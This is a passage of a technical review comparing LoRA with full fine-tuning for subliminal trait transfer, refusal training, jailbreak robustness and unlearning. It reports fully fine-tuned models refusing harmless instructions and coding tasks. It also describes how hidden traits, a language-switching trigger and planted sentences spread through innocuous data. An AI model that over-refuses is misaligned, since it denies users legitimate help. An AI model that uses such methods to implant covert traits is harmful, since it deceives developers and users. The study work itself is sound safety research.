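The right side of the U survived. On 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student 3 per cent. Nief and colleagues were therefore right that full fine-tuning transfers very little from a dataset of this size, and right that high ranks transfer less. (Drake and Eberstadt's rank series for emergent misalignment also falls with rank, but without such retuning.)

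Poor tuning may also explain why some traits seemed unable to transfer. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for rabbits and frogs didn't transfer to Qwen2.5-7B, and linked this to weak steering vectors for those traits. Feng and colleagues used a higher learning rate and got strong transfer at rank 1 for rabbits, frogs and kangaroos, the last of which Cloud and colleagues had reported as a failure. Only a narrow range of learning rates worked.

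### Choosing the learning rate by the trait

For each LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate whose student showed the trait most strongly. They excluded students that no longer wrote coherent answers.

This is a sensible way to find out whether a method can transfer the trait, because it gives every method its best chance. It also makes the failure of full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists more convincing, since no learning rate in the sweep produced much transfer. But it doesn't show how often the trait would appear in ordinary practice, where a developer who didn't know about the trait would choose the learning rate by the loss on held-out data.

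When Feng and colleagues selected the learning rates with the lowest loss, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins. For owls and dogs, transfer was low at every rank because the selected rates were too low to transfer the trait. The 87 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit for that setting. An experimenter who selected rates by loss and studied only owls would have found little difference between a rank-1 adapter and full fine-tuning.

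### Penalties on the weights

Feng and colleagues argue that capping the rank amplifies the trait because it is a form of regularisation, meaning that it pushes training towards simpler or smaller changes. If they are right, other forms of regularisation should amplify the trait too.

They first tried penalties on the size of the adapter's weights. The L2 penalty shrinks every weight θ a little after each step,

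θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ,

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, so small weights become exactly zero. They tested both on 10,000 lists, which was too few for high-rank adapters to pick up the trait unaided:

| Adapter | Penalty | Effective rank of the update | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | None | 4.3 | 62% |
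| Rank 128 | None | 36.6 | 0% |
| Rank 128 | L1 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Rank 128 | L2 | 1.4 | 78% |
| Rank 256 | L1 | 44.8 | 71% |
| Rank 256 | L2 | 1.6 | 79% |

A rank-128 adapter could thus go from showing no transfer to showing more than the unpenalised rank-8 adapter did, even though its rank stayed the same. This is strong evidence against the idea that the trait depends on a particular rank.

The L2 result is weaker evidence against an effect of LoRA itself, because a penalty on the two thin matrices also favours a low-rank product. For any update BA with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, a standard result says that

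½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ σ₁ + σ₂ + …,

and the best choice of A and B reaches equality. An update with two directions of strength 1 costs at least 2. An update of the same overall size in a single direction has strength 1.41 and costs only 1.41. Adam complicates this a little, but it fits the collapse to an effective rank of about 1.5. The L2 penalty may therefore have worked by turning a high-rank adapter into a low-rank one.

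The L1 students are harder to explain that way. At rank 256, the L1-trained update had a higher effective rank than the unpenalised rank-128 update, yet the student still named cats 71 per cent of the time.

Under full fine-tuning, the same penalties act on the distance from the original weights, which doesn't favour a low rank. In a related setting with natural-language data, Feng and colleagues found that the penalties raised a fully fine-tuned student's rate only from 14 to about 20 per cent. So the results with these penalties show that LoRA's effect isn't tied to a small r, but not that any regulariser can make full fine-tuning behave like LoRA.

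### How many lists full fine-tuning needs

With more data, full fine-tuning also transferred the trait. With 10,000 lists, only the students with the lowest LoRA ranks acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students at every rank acquired it to nearly the same degree, and the fully fine-tuned student acquired it too. A fully fine-tuned owl student reached 86 per cent on a million lists, and a dog student acquired its preference only with a million lists.

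Feng and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning needs orders of magnitude more data with full fine-tuning than with rank-2 LoRA. For cats, the threshold for full fine-tuning lies between 25,800 and 500,000 lists. Since the effect also appears with full fine-tuning, we can reject the claim that it is an artifact of LoRA.

A run on 500,000 lists also takes about ten times as many steps as two passes through 25,800, so longer training might have been the cause. To check, Feng and colleagues repeated 10,000 lists for 40 passes, or about 6,000 steps. The students soon memorised the lists. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but in high-rank students it stayed below the level that two passes through 25,800 different lists had produced. The number of different examples therefore matters more than the number of steps.

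They explain this as another form of regularisation. A student can fit a few thousand lists by memorising each one, but every new list adds more to memorise, whereas the teacher's bias helps with all of them without becoming more complex. With enough lists, learning the bias becomes the simpler solution.

Limited capacity can't be the explanation, because students learned the trait even when they could have memorised the data. A list of ten numbers below 1,000 contains at most about 100 bits of information, so 10,000 lists contain at most about a million bits. A rank-1 adapter on every block matrix of Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million weights and can store roughly 5 million bits, yet it learned the trait. The whole model can store about 15 billion bits, 150 times the information in a million lists, and it also learned the trait. Rank and data must therefore influence which solution training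 finds when several would fit the data.

Another possibility is that more lists give the student a better estimate of the teacher's direction. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a known steering vector from noisy data. If the noise is independent, averaging reduces the error by the square root of the number of examples, so going from 10,000 to 500,000 lists would cut it by a factor of about seven. A high-rank student can fit the noise in more directions and would need more examples. This explanation overlaps with the regularisation account, and the experiments on data size can't separate the two.

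Full fine-tuning and LoRA both put the trait in the strongest directions of their weight updates, but the full fine-tuning update also contained hundreds of other directions. Feng and colleagues kept only the strongest singular directions of the update to each matrix, then scaled the result back up to the size of the full update. For the fully fine-tuned owl student trained on a million lists, one direction per matrix gave 52 per cent owls. Eight gave 86 per cent, as much as the whole update, though they made up only 3 per cent of its squared size. For a rank-8 LoRA student, a single direction gave 99 per cent without rescaling.

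### Stronger teachers and other optimizers

Full fine-tuning can also transfer a trait from a small dataset if the teacher's signal is strong enough. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector trained to make the teacher produce a target word or phrase. They added this vector at nearly every layer while the teacher wrote its lists. On average across four models, students trained for four passes on 10,000 of these lists acquired the bias under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Two of the models came from the Llama and Phi families, where a prompted teacher had little effect. For Qwen, Morgulis and Hewitt used a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and a tenth of that for full fine-tuning.

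Feng and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with one seed. LoRA transferred preferences for owls, cats and dogs about equally well at every rank from 1 to 256. Full fine-tuning transferred the owl and cat preferences less strongly than LoRA, and the dog preference about as well. The decline in transfer as rank increases is therefore not universal either, since it disappears with a strong signal or a large dataset.

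A prompted teacher may not pass on its preference as easily, because a single vector trained for the purpose is an unusually clean signal and suits the kind of change that students learn best. Morgulis and Hewitt also tried to transfer harmful or false sentences, such as "AI is superior to humans". Training made these sentences more probable, but not enough for the students to say them more than rarely.

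Researchers have had a similar dispute over the choice of optimizer. Blank and colleagues reported that plain gradient descent reached about the same training loss as Adam without transferring the trait. They traced the failure to a small fraction of adapter weights with very large gradients, which dominate the updates in plain gradient descent but not in Adam, because Adam rescales the step for each weight. Nief and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent, as did Morgulis and Hewitt, whose search over learning rates ended at 0.3 to 1. Blank and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce one such result.

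Data size again explains much of the disagreement, at least for prompted teachers. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students with plain gradient descent for about 4,500 steps. The students acquired the trait from 100,000 different lists but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. With Adam, they acquired it from both datasets. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) found that the optimizer can also store part of the signal, because Adam's running average of the gradients continued to change the weights after the biased data had ended.

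### Phantom transfer and logit-linear selection

Feng and colleagues tested two related effects that occur with ordinary text. In one, phantom transfer, first described by Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model that favours a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism answers everyday instructions. Rules and a judging model then remove every answer that seems to refer to the target. A Gemma-3-4B student trained on the remaining answers still tends to name the target when asked for its favourite country or religion.

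Every LoRA rank transferred these preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning did. The rate for Catholicism was 54% at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% under full fine-tuning. Choosing the learning rate by held-out loss gave much the same result, so an ordinary developer would also see this difference here.

Phantom transfer probably works partly through a different mechanism, since it can cross between model families. In the Catholicism data, about one answer in two hundred contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", so the text isn't free of the trait. When Feng and colleagues filtered newly generated data with a stronger judge, the rate at rank 1 fell by about half.

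Logit-linear selection, a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues, needs no teacher-written text at all. It starts from an existing dataset in which each prompt p has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. The system prompt s states the trait, for example a love of owls. Each pair gets the score

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)],

which measures how much the system prompt shifts the model towards the preferred answer. The experimenter keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student to favour the preferred answers, without the system prompt.

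In Feng and colleagues' experiments with OLMo-2-1B, low-rank adapters again produced a stronger preference for owls than full fine-tuning did, wherever the trait transferred. The models were trained with direct preference optimization, in which a setting β controls how strongly drift from the original model is penalised. On one dataset, raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the trait at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning, but raising it further to 0.64 removed some or all of the gain. Because this penalty acts on the model's outputs and doesn't depend on rank, the gain at 0.16 supports the regularisation account better than the weight-penalty results do.

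### Traits that need more than one direction

A love of cats may be about the simplest change to make to a language model. Feng and colleagues also tested a hidden trigger, with a set-up from Dubiński and colleagues. The teacher, a Qwen3.5-9B model with a rank-8 adapter, answered in French if a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The students trained on about 90,000 number lists, this time learning to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token.

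The trigger transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and even less well from rank 32 upwards. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer it at any learning rate, even though the fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. The two methods had equal target performance but different off-target behaviour, so an experimenter who compared only the loss would have judged them equivalent.

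Students trained only on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions also improved at a more useful ability, counting letters in a string of words. LoRA students improved by about the same amount at ranks from 1 to 128, and fully fine-tuned students improved about half as much.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the best rank matches the number of directions the trait requires. When they cut the trigger teacher's adapter down to its strongest directions, the teacher needed about three to keep its full preference for French over English. But both teachers had learned their traits through adapters, which may be why the traits were low-rank. A teacher trained with full fine-tuning might pass on a trait that is harder for low-rank students to copy.

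Results from a small image classifier give some support to their idea. Cloud and colleagues had shown that a student network could learn to recognise handwritten digits by matching a trained teacher's unrelated outputs on random noise. When Feng and colleagues trained such students with LoRA on enough noise images, accuracy rose with rank up to about 16 and then levelled off. Telling ten digits apart evidently requires more directions than a preference for an animal does. Higher ranks and full fine-tuning again needed more data to reach the same accuracy.

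### Evidence from images

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found transfer at high LoRA ranks and under full fine-tuning in a different model. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles text and images, on 100,000 number lists from teacher models that favoured a particular animal or colour. They measured whether the student's representations of unrelated photographs had moved towards pictures of that animal or colour.

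The representations moved in that direction for 9 of 12 students at rank 64 and 10 of 12 at rank 256. The log-probability of the trait as an answer rose in all 12 students at every rank, by an average of 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. Nief and colleagues saw a much steeper fall at high ranks, but they used a tenth as many lists and another model, and they measured sampled answers instead of log-probabilities. The log-probability of an answer can rise a good deal before the model starts to give that answer, so the different measures may explain part of the difference in results.

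Amjith and colleagues also used their students as the prompt-reading component of an image generator. They gave it the prompt "My favorite animal." and counted the pictures that showed a cat. Two fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points over the original model, and LoRA students raised it by 9.9. This shows transfer from a prompted teacher under full fine-tuning, without a specially trained steering vector. It doesn't show that full fine-tuning transfers more than LoRA, because the confidence intervals overlap and the comparison covers only one animal and one prompt.

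They also developed a way to find a hidden trait from the weights alone. It measures how strongly an adapter's update points towards the model's representation of each of 12,688 English words. The trait ranked among the top ten words for all 30 rank-8 students trained on animals and colours, and for 10 of 12 students at rank 256. The method might work less well on a fully fine-tuned model. In Feng and colleagues' owl student, the strongest direction made up about 1 per cent of the update's squared size, compared with 41 per cent in a rank-8 adapter trained on fewer lists.

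## Safety and preference training with adapters

The experiments on emergent misalignment and subliminal learning gave models undesirable traits. Researchers also use adapters to make models refuse harmful requests or write answers that people prefer. They should then check for off-target effects of this training, such as worse reasoning or refusals of harmless requests.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt x, in which someone has marked one answer, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model R on these pairs by minimising

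−log sigmoid(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the better answer's lead in score grows. The language model then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for drift. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model π on the pairs themselves, by minimising

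−log sigmoid(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]),

where π₀ is the model before training. The one-bit limit on learning from a single reward doesn't carry over to DPO, because the answers usually come from a dataset and their wording can teach the model things it would never have written itself.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In an early test, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA-7B with rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices (*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*). When other models judged the answers, it beat an older OpenAI model 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.7 per cent for a fully fine-tuned model. But Sun and colleagues had only two GPUs and couldn't run full fine-tuning, so they used another team's published checkpoint, which had been trained for fewer steps.

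When the models wrote short biographies, 39.4 per cent of the LoRA model's claims were correct, compared with 34.5 per cent for the fully fine-tuned model and 39.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. The fully fine-tuned model wrote longer answers, which leave more room for error, but length probably doesn't fully explain the gap. A LoRA model trained without the KL penalty wrote nearly as much and still scored 38.4 per cent. That model also drifted about six times as far as one trained with the usual penalty, so the penalty was still needed to limit drift when using an adapter.

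Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google ran both LoRA and full fine-tuning in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The table shows their results for PaLM 2 S, in per cent. The first two columns show how often the reward model ranked a pair of answers correctly, and the last two show how the language model performed after reinforcement learning, as judged by a larger model.

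| Method | Reward model, harmlessness | Reward model, helpfulness | Harmless answers | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.6 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 63.0 |
| LoRA rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 96.4 | 61.3 |
| LoRA rank 8 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 97.7 | 58.3 |
| LoRA rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 96.7 | 60.1 |
| LoRA rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 98.2 | 57.9 |

In experiments by Sidahmed and colleagues, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on harmlessness at every rank and trailed it by two to five points on helpfulness. Their headline figures for LoRA are 98.2, from rank 1, and 61.3, from rank 16, and combining ranks this way makes LoRA look slightly better than it was. They also put adapters only on the attention matrices, the placement Schulman found weakest, so better-placed adapters might have closed the helpfulness gap.

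This is good evidence that adapters can fit human preferences. It doesn't show how much less helpful a model becomes when it is trained to be harmless, because Sidahmed and colleagues trained separate models for harmlessness and helpfulness. Even a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on harmlessness.

### Refusal training and DPO on the same data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, measured safety and loss of general ability in the same models. They trained on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Refusal training used SFT to teach the model to give a safe response to each prompt, while DPO taught it to prefer the safe response to an unsafe one. The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and a tenth of that for full fine-tuning.

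The table gives results for two of the four models, in percent. Unsafe answers are those that a safety classifier flagged on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts not in the training data. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
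| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| | DPO, full | 15.95 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| | DPO, LoRA | 29.40 | 71.6 | 70.2 |
| | Refusals, full | 0.05 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| | Refusals, LoRA | 7.80 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 45.8 | 54.5 |
| | DPO, full | 6.45 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| | DPO, LoRA | 11.15 | 46.2 | 54.4 |
| | Refusals, full | 0.05 | 32.6 | 9.3 |
| | Refusals, LoRA | 0.45 | 45.6 | 53.5 |

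With DPO, LoRA preserved the abilities of all four models but left them less safe than full fine-tuning did. The trade-off was better with refusal training. On Llama, LoRA removed nearly all the unsafe answers with almost no loss of ability, while full fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score by 13 points.

Lost knowledge alone can't explain a score of 9 or 12 on a test where guessing gives 25. Mou and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless instructions. When they added 12,000 ordinary examples to Llama's refusal training, its general-knowledge score rose to 63.4, above its starting score. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore due to models refusing or answering in the wrong form. But some of the loss was probably real, because Qwen's mathematics score stayed at 61.4 even with the ordinary examples.

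Adding the ordinary examples to full fine-tuning also helps to show whether LoRA offers a different trade-off or just weaker training. With them, full DPO on Qwen produced 29.95 per cent unsafe answers and a mathematics score of 69.2, close to LoRA's 29.40 per cent and 71.6. It was somewhat safer than LoRA on two other jailbreak tests. On this model, LoRA's advantage under DPO nearly disappears when full fine-tuning uses a suitable mixture of data. The advantage remains in refusal training, where full fine-tuning with the mixture was less safe on WildJailbreak and worse at mathematics than LoRA.

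Mou and colleagues also trained models in three rounds, adding new types of jailbreak each time. By the end, 1.5 per cent of Llama's answers were unsafe with LoRA and 8.65 per cent with full fine-tuning. Its general-knowledge scores were 53.7 and 44.7, respectively. However, they used refusal training for LoRA and DPO for full fine-tuning, so these differences may be due to the adapter, the training objective or both.

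### Why the adapter does less damage

LoRA changed the weights of most layers more than full fine-tuning did in these experiments, so a smaller update can't explain why LoRA did less damage. Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to the directions of the updates. An update ΔW adds ΔWx to a matrix's output for the input x, so it has no effect on inputs orthogonal to its input directions. They compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The highest similarity was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

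Eight directions are a small sample of the thousands in the original matrix, which uses the others too. This explanation also conflicts with the findings of Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that LoRA adds strong directions unlike the original ones and linked these "intruder dimensions" to more forgetting. If similar geometry appears with forgetting in one study and without it in another, geometry can't be the full explanation.

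### Safety training of reasoning models

Training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests can make them worse at solving problems, a loss that Huang and colleagues (2025) measured under full fine-tuning and called the "safety tax". In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether adapters avoid it. They took Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and trained them on harmful requests paired with short refusals. They then measured safety on 310 new harmful requests, and reasoning on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

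Xue and Mirzasoleiman report most of their scores only in plots, but these clearly show that full fine-tuning made the models safe and considerably worse at reasoning. With rank-4 adapters on the MLP matrices, the 7-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat its original scores in mathematics and programming and did slightly worse in science. Its safety score was about 0.03 lower than under full fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14-billion-parameter model was about as safe under either method and lost a little reasoning ability even with LoRA. Rank-1 adapters were sufficient and often gave the best results.

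Here too, some of the apparent loss of ability was due to refusals, as the fully fine-tuned models often declined ordinary programming tasks. An earlier team had reported high programming scores for such a model, but their test began each answer with a sentence introducing the code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that this opening made the model write programs it would otherwise have refused, which would mean it could still program.

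Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, though LoRA made ten passes through the data and full fine-tuning made five. Schulman found that the best rate for LoRA is ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of 33. By either ratio, a rate that suits full fine-tuning is far too low for LoRA. The adapters still learned to refuse, which suggests that refusing is easy to learn and that much gentler full fine-tuning might have been enough. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the models after every pass, so the damage doesn't come only from the later passes. Mou and colleagues also saw large losses from full fine-tuning at a rate fifty times lower, so I would not expect a lower rate to remove the whole difference.

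Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their results with a theorem about a linear model. Call W_ft the part of the weights that reads the signal in the safety data, Θ its ideal value, and W_rest the part that holds the model's earlier ability. Apart from noise, the safety data contain nothing for W_rest to read. The training loss is then

s² ‖W_ft − Θ‖² + σ² ‖W_rest‖²,

where s is the strength of the signal and σ that of the noise. The second term pulls the earlier ability towards zero, because any weight that reads noise adds error. Full fine-tuning reaches the minimum of both terms and forgets everything. A low-rank adapter has to use its limited rank on the first term. If its rank exceeds what the safety task needs by Δ, the loss on the earlier task is at most about CΔ/d, where C is the loss from forgetting everything and d is the number of directions over which the earlier ability is spread.

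The theorem assumes that full fine-tuning runs until it converges. Under gradient descent, the second term shrinks more slowly than the first by a factor of about s²/σ². If the noise is a hundredth as strong as the signal, forgetting takes about 10,000 times as many steps as learning to refuse, so a developer could stop training after the model learns to refuse and before it forgets. The theorem therefore shows how an adapter can protect an ability, but it doesn't show that ordinary full fine-tuning must destroy it.

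The theory also predicts that LoRA will do worse when the earlier ability is simple, with a small d. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which doesn't write out long reasoning, and LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and following instructions. But Mou and colleagues got good results from LoRA on larger models of the same kind. On Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training with LoRA changed the conversation quality score only from 7.65 to 7.64 out of 10, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 6.64. The poor result on the 1.5B model may therefore be due more to its size than to the simplicity of its task.

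### Safety methods tested only on adapters

These results are encouraging for developers who intend to release a model with a LoRA adapter, but they are a problem for research that uses LoRA in place of full fine-tuning to save compute. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) studies how to stop safety training from causing refusals of harmless requests, and it used rank-8 adapters for all of its supervised safety training. Mou and colleagues found that this side effect was much worse under full fine-tuning.

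A safety method tested with LoRA may seem to have few side effects because of the adapter. Before using the method to train all of a model's weights, a developer would need to measure the side effects again under full fine-tuning, comparing LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that refuse harmful requests equally often. The developer would also need to remeasure the safety benefit, since the LoRA experiments underestimated how much DPO could improve safety.

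### Classifying prompts as safe or unsafe

Some developers leave the main model alone and train a small classifier to screen its prompts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, whose learning-rate sweep showed how easily poor tuning can handicap LoRA, also asked whether the gap depends on the form of the classifier's answer. It compared three "task formats":

- a classification head, a small new output layer that scores the two labels
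- a generated verdict, in which the model writes "safe" or "unsafe"
- a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason

The reason comes after the verdict, so it can't influence the decision in use. It can only change what the model learns in training.

The experiment used two 400-million-parameter models, an encoder and a text-generating decoder, pretrained on the same data. Each was trained for one pass over 29,095 prompts, using either rank-16 adapters on all linear layers or full fine-tuning. The scores below are percentage accuracies, averaged with equal weight on safe and unsafe prompts and over 15 random seeds (nine for the models that gave reasons).

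| Model and format | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, classification head | Chosen in advance | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder, verdict | Chosen in advance | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | Chosen in advance | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Encoder, classification head | Chosen in advance | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Encoder, classification head | Tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 |

Tuning the learning rates closed the gap, and so did adding a reason. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help, so the content of the reason matters. The adapter's capacity can't explain the original gap, because the adapter has 8.1 million weights and the 29,095 labels contain at most 29,095 bits. However, the decoder's learning rates were never tuned, and reasons might help LoRA less at a better learning rate.

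LoRA and full fine-tuning differed more on unfamiliar prompts. At the rates chosen in advance, the decoders that wrote only a verdict were less than three points apart in accuracy on familiar prompts. However, the LoRA decoder wrongly flagged 66 per cent of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 46 per cent under full fine-tuning. When the decoders also wrote a reason, the figures were 29 per cent for LoRA and 34 per cent for full fine-tuning. Both methods can therefore make a model too cautious, and similar accuracy on the training task is a poor guide to how cautious each model will be.

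### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on grade-school mathematics alone made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82 to 95 per cent.

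In a direct comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found that after training on harmless data, harmful requests succeeded 85 per cent of the time with LoRA and 63 per cent with full fine-tuning. LoRA's reputation for forgetting less would suggest the opposite. The two runs may have differed in how strongly they trained the model, so this comparison alone doesn't show that adapters generally weaken refusals more. It does show that developers can't assume an adapter that preserves scores in mathematics or general knowledge will also preserve refusals.

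## Unlearning with adapters, and tests of whether it lasts

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. Unlearning is training meant to remove it. Developers want to use unlearning on private data, copyrighted text and information that could help someone cause mass harm, because retraining a large model from scratch without the documents containing this material costs too much.

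A typical run uses two collections of text. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. A common refinement called gradient difference also lowers the loss on the retain set:

minimise L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ).

Some researchers train an adapter to remove knowledge. Others train an adapter on a model that has already unlearned something, to see whether the knowledge comes back. A badly tuned adapter removes too little in the first case, which the researchers notice, but in the second it recovers too little, which looks like successful unlearning.

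### What an adapter leaves in place

LoRA produces an adapted matrix W' = W + BA, leaving out the scaling factor, and never changes W. If a developer ships the adapter as a separate file, anyone who has the base model can leave the adapter off and get back everything the model was supposed to forget. That may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls which files it loads, but a separate adapter offers no protection once the weights are public.

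A developer can instead merge the adapter by adding BA to W and releasing only the sum. Undoing the change exactly then requires a copy of the original weights, which people can usually download if the model is open. Even after merging, BA has rank r, so the merged matrix's output can differ from the original's in at most r directions. Such a limited change is a reason to suspect that the adapter only masks the knowledge, so that the model still stores it but stops expressing it.

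Low rank doesn't prove this, however. Suppose a single term σuvᵀ in W carries a fact. A rank-1 adapter with BA = −σuvᵀ removes the fact by deleting that term completely. Another rank-1 adapter could mask the fact by leaving the term alone and adding a signal that later layers turn into a wrong answer. The limit of r directions also applies to each matrix separately. Later layers receive altered inputs, so the model's final answers can change in many more than r ways.

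Full fine-tuning has no such limit, but it uses the same training signal. Gradient ascent trains a model to make certain text unlikely, and suppressing the text achieves this just as well as erasing the underlying knowledge. A fully fine-tuned model can therefore mask knowledge too, and the number of weights that changed doesn't show whether the knowledge was masked or erased.

Relearning tests give better evidence. In a careful version, researchers divide the facts to be unlearned into two groups that share as little information as possible. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model on one and test it on the other. The retraining gives the model no direct information about the second group, so if the model can answer questions about that group again, it had probably kept those facts.

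### Plain LoRA and LoKU

An early study of unlearning with adapters, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024), found that plain LoRA did badly. The researchers tried to make GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, forget 32 text sequences from a public collection used to test whether models repeat their training data. With gradient difference as the objective, plain LoRA had still not forgotten enough after 20 passes. Longer training or a higher learning rate made it forget, but the model then lost much of its reasoning and dialogue ability. Full fine-tuning with the same objective did far less damage.

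Cha and colleagues attribute the gap to a "lack of plasticity" in LoRA. They suspect that random initialization combined with a low rank restricts the early updates too much. Storage capacity is an unlikely cause, since 32 sequences contain very little information. They propose two changes, together called LoKU (Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning).

The first is a new loss. If a model gives the unwanted token a probability p, gradient ascent pushes down that token's score (the number from which the model computes its probability) in proportion to 1 − p. The push is weakest when the model is sure of the token and strongest once the token has become improbable. The loss also has no lower limit, so training can go on damaging the model long after it has forgotten. LoKU minimises

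1 + p(unwanted token) − p(most likely other token).

This loss falls from 2, when the unwanted token has probability 1, to 0, when the closest alternative has probability 1. It pushes the unwanted token's probability down less as that probability approaches zero.

The second change is to the adapter's initial weights. Cha and colleagues estimate how much each of the model's weights matters to the forget set and to the retain set by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over each set. They then start the adapter from a low-rank approximation of the weights that matter most to the forget set relative to the retain set, so training acts on those weights from the first step.

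A method that starts this way normally subtracts the same part from the frozen matrix, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Detaching the adapter wouldn't restore the original model, because the frozen matrix no longer contains that part. The total change to a matrix can also have rank up to 2r, since it is the difference between the final adapter and a nonzero starting adapter.

With both changes, the adapter performed about as well as full fine-tuning on nine classification tasks, four dialogue tasks and general text prediction, so low rank did not make plain LoRA's failure unavoidable. But the comparison pairs LoKU's loss with the adapter and gradient difference with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well full fine-tuning would do with the better loss. The new loss also trains the model to produce a different next token, which it can do without losing the original.

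### LUNE and changed answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for adapters in *LUNE*. Their method trains a rank-16 adapter only on "negative examples", which contradict the fact the model should forget. For instance, to make the model forget that Paris is the capital of France, the method trains the adapter on "The capital of France is Lyon".

LUNE was tested on four benchmarks: EDU-RELAT (invented family relations), RWKU (real-world facts), KnowUnDo (privacy-sensitive facts) and TOFU (profiles of invented authors). The tests used Llama-2-7B for KnowUnDo and Mistral-7B, another open model, for the rest. LUNE scored 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points higher than a full fine-tuning baseline on unlearning success and 4.1 to 4.9 points higher on retained general ability. It also did better on resistance to rephrased questions and on a privacy test.

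Liu and colleagues report three exceptions, in which another method narrowly beat theirs. An earlier method by Yao and colleagues, which also trains on negative examples, did better with full fine-tuning on unlearning success for EDU-RELAT (91.6 against 91.2 per cent) and on rephrased questions for KnowUnDo (84.2 against 83.9). LoKU did better on the privacy test for TOFU.

Liu and colleagues also ran Yao's method with an adapter, which allows a more direct comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. These are the rates of unlearning success, in per cent:

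| Benchmark | LUNE (LoRA) | Full fine-tuning baseline | Yao's method, full | Yao's method, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT | 91.2 | 88.7 | 91.6 | 89.3 |
| RWKU | 88.5 | 85.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| KnowUnDo | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 87.4 |
| TOFU | 89.0 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 84.2 |

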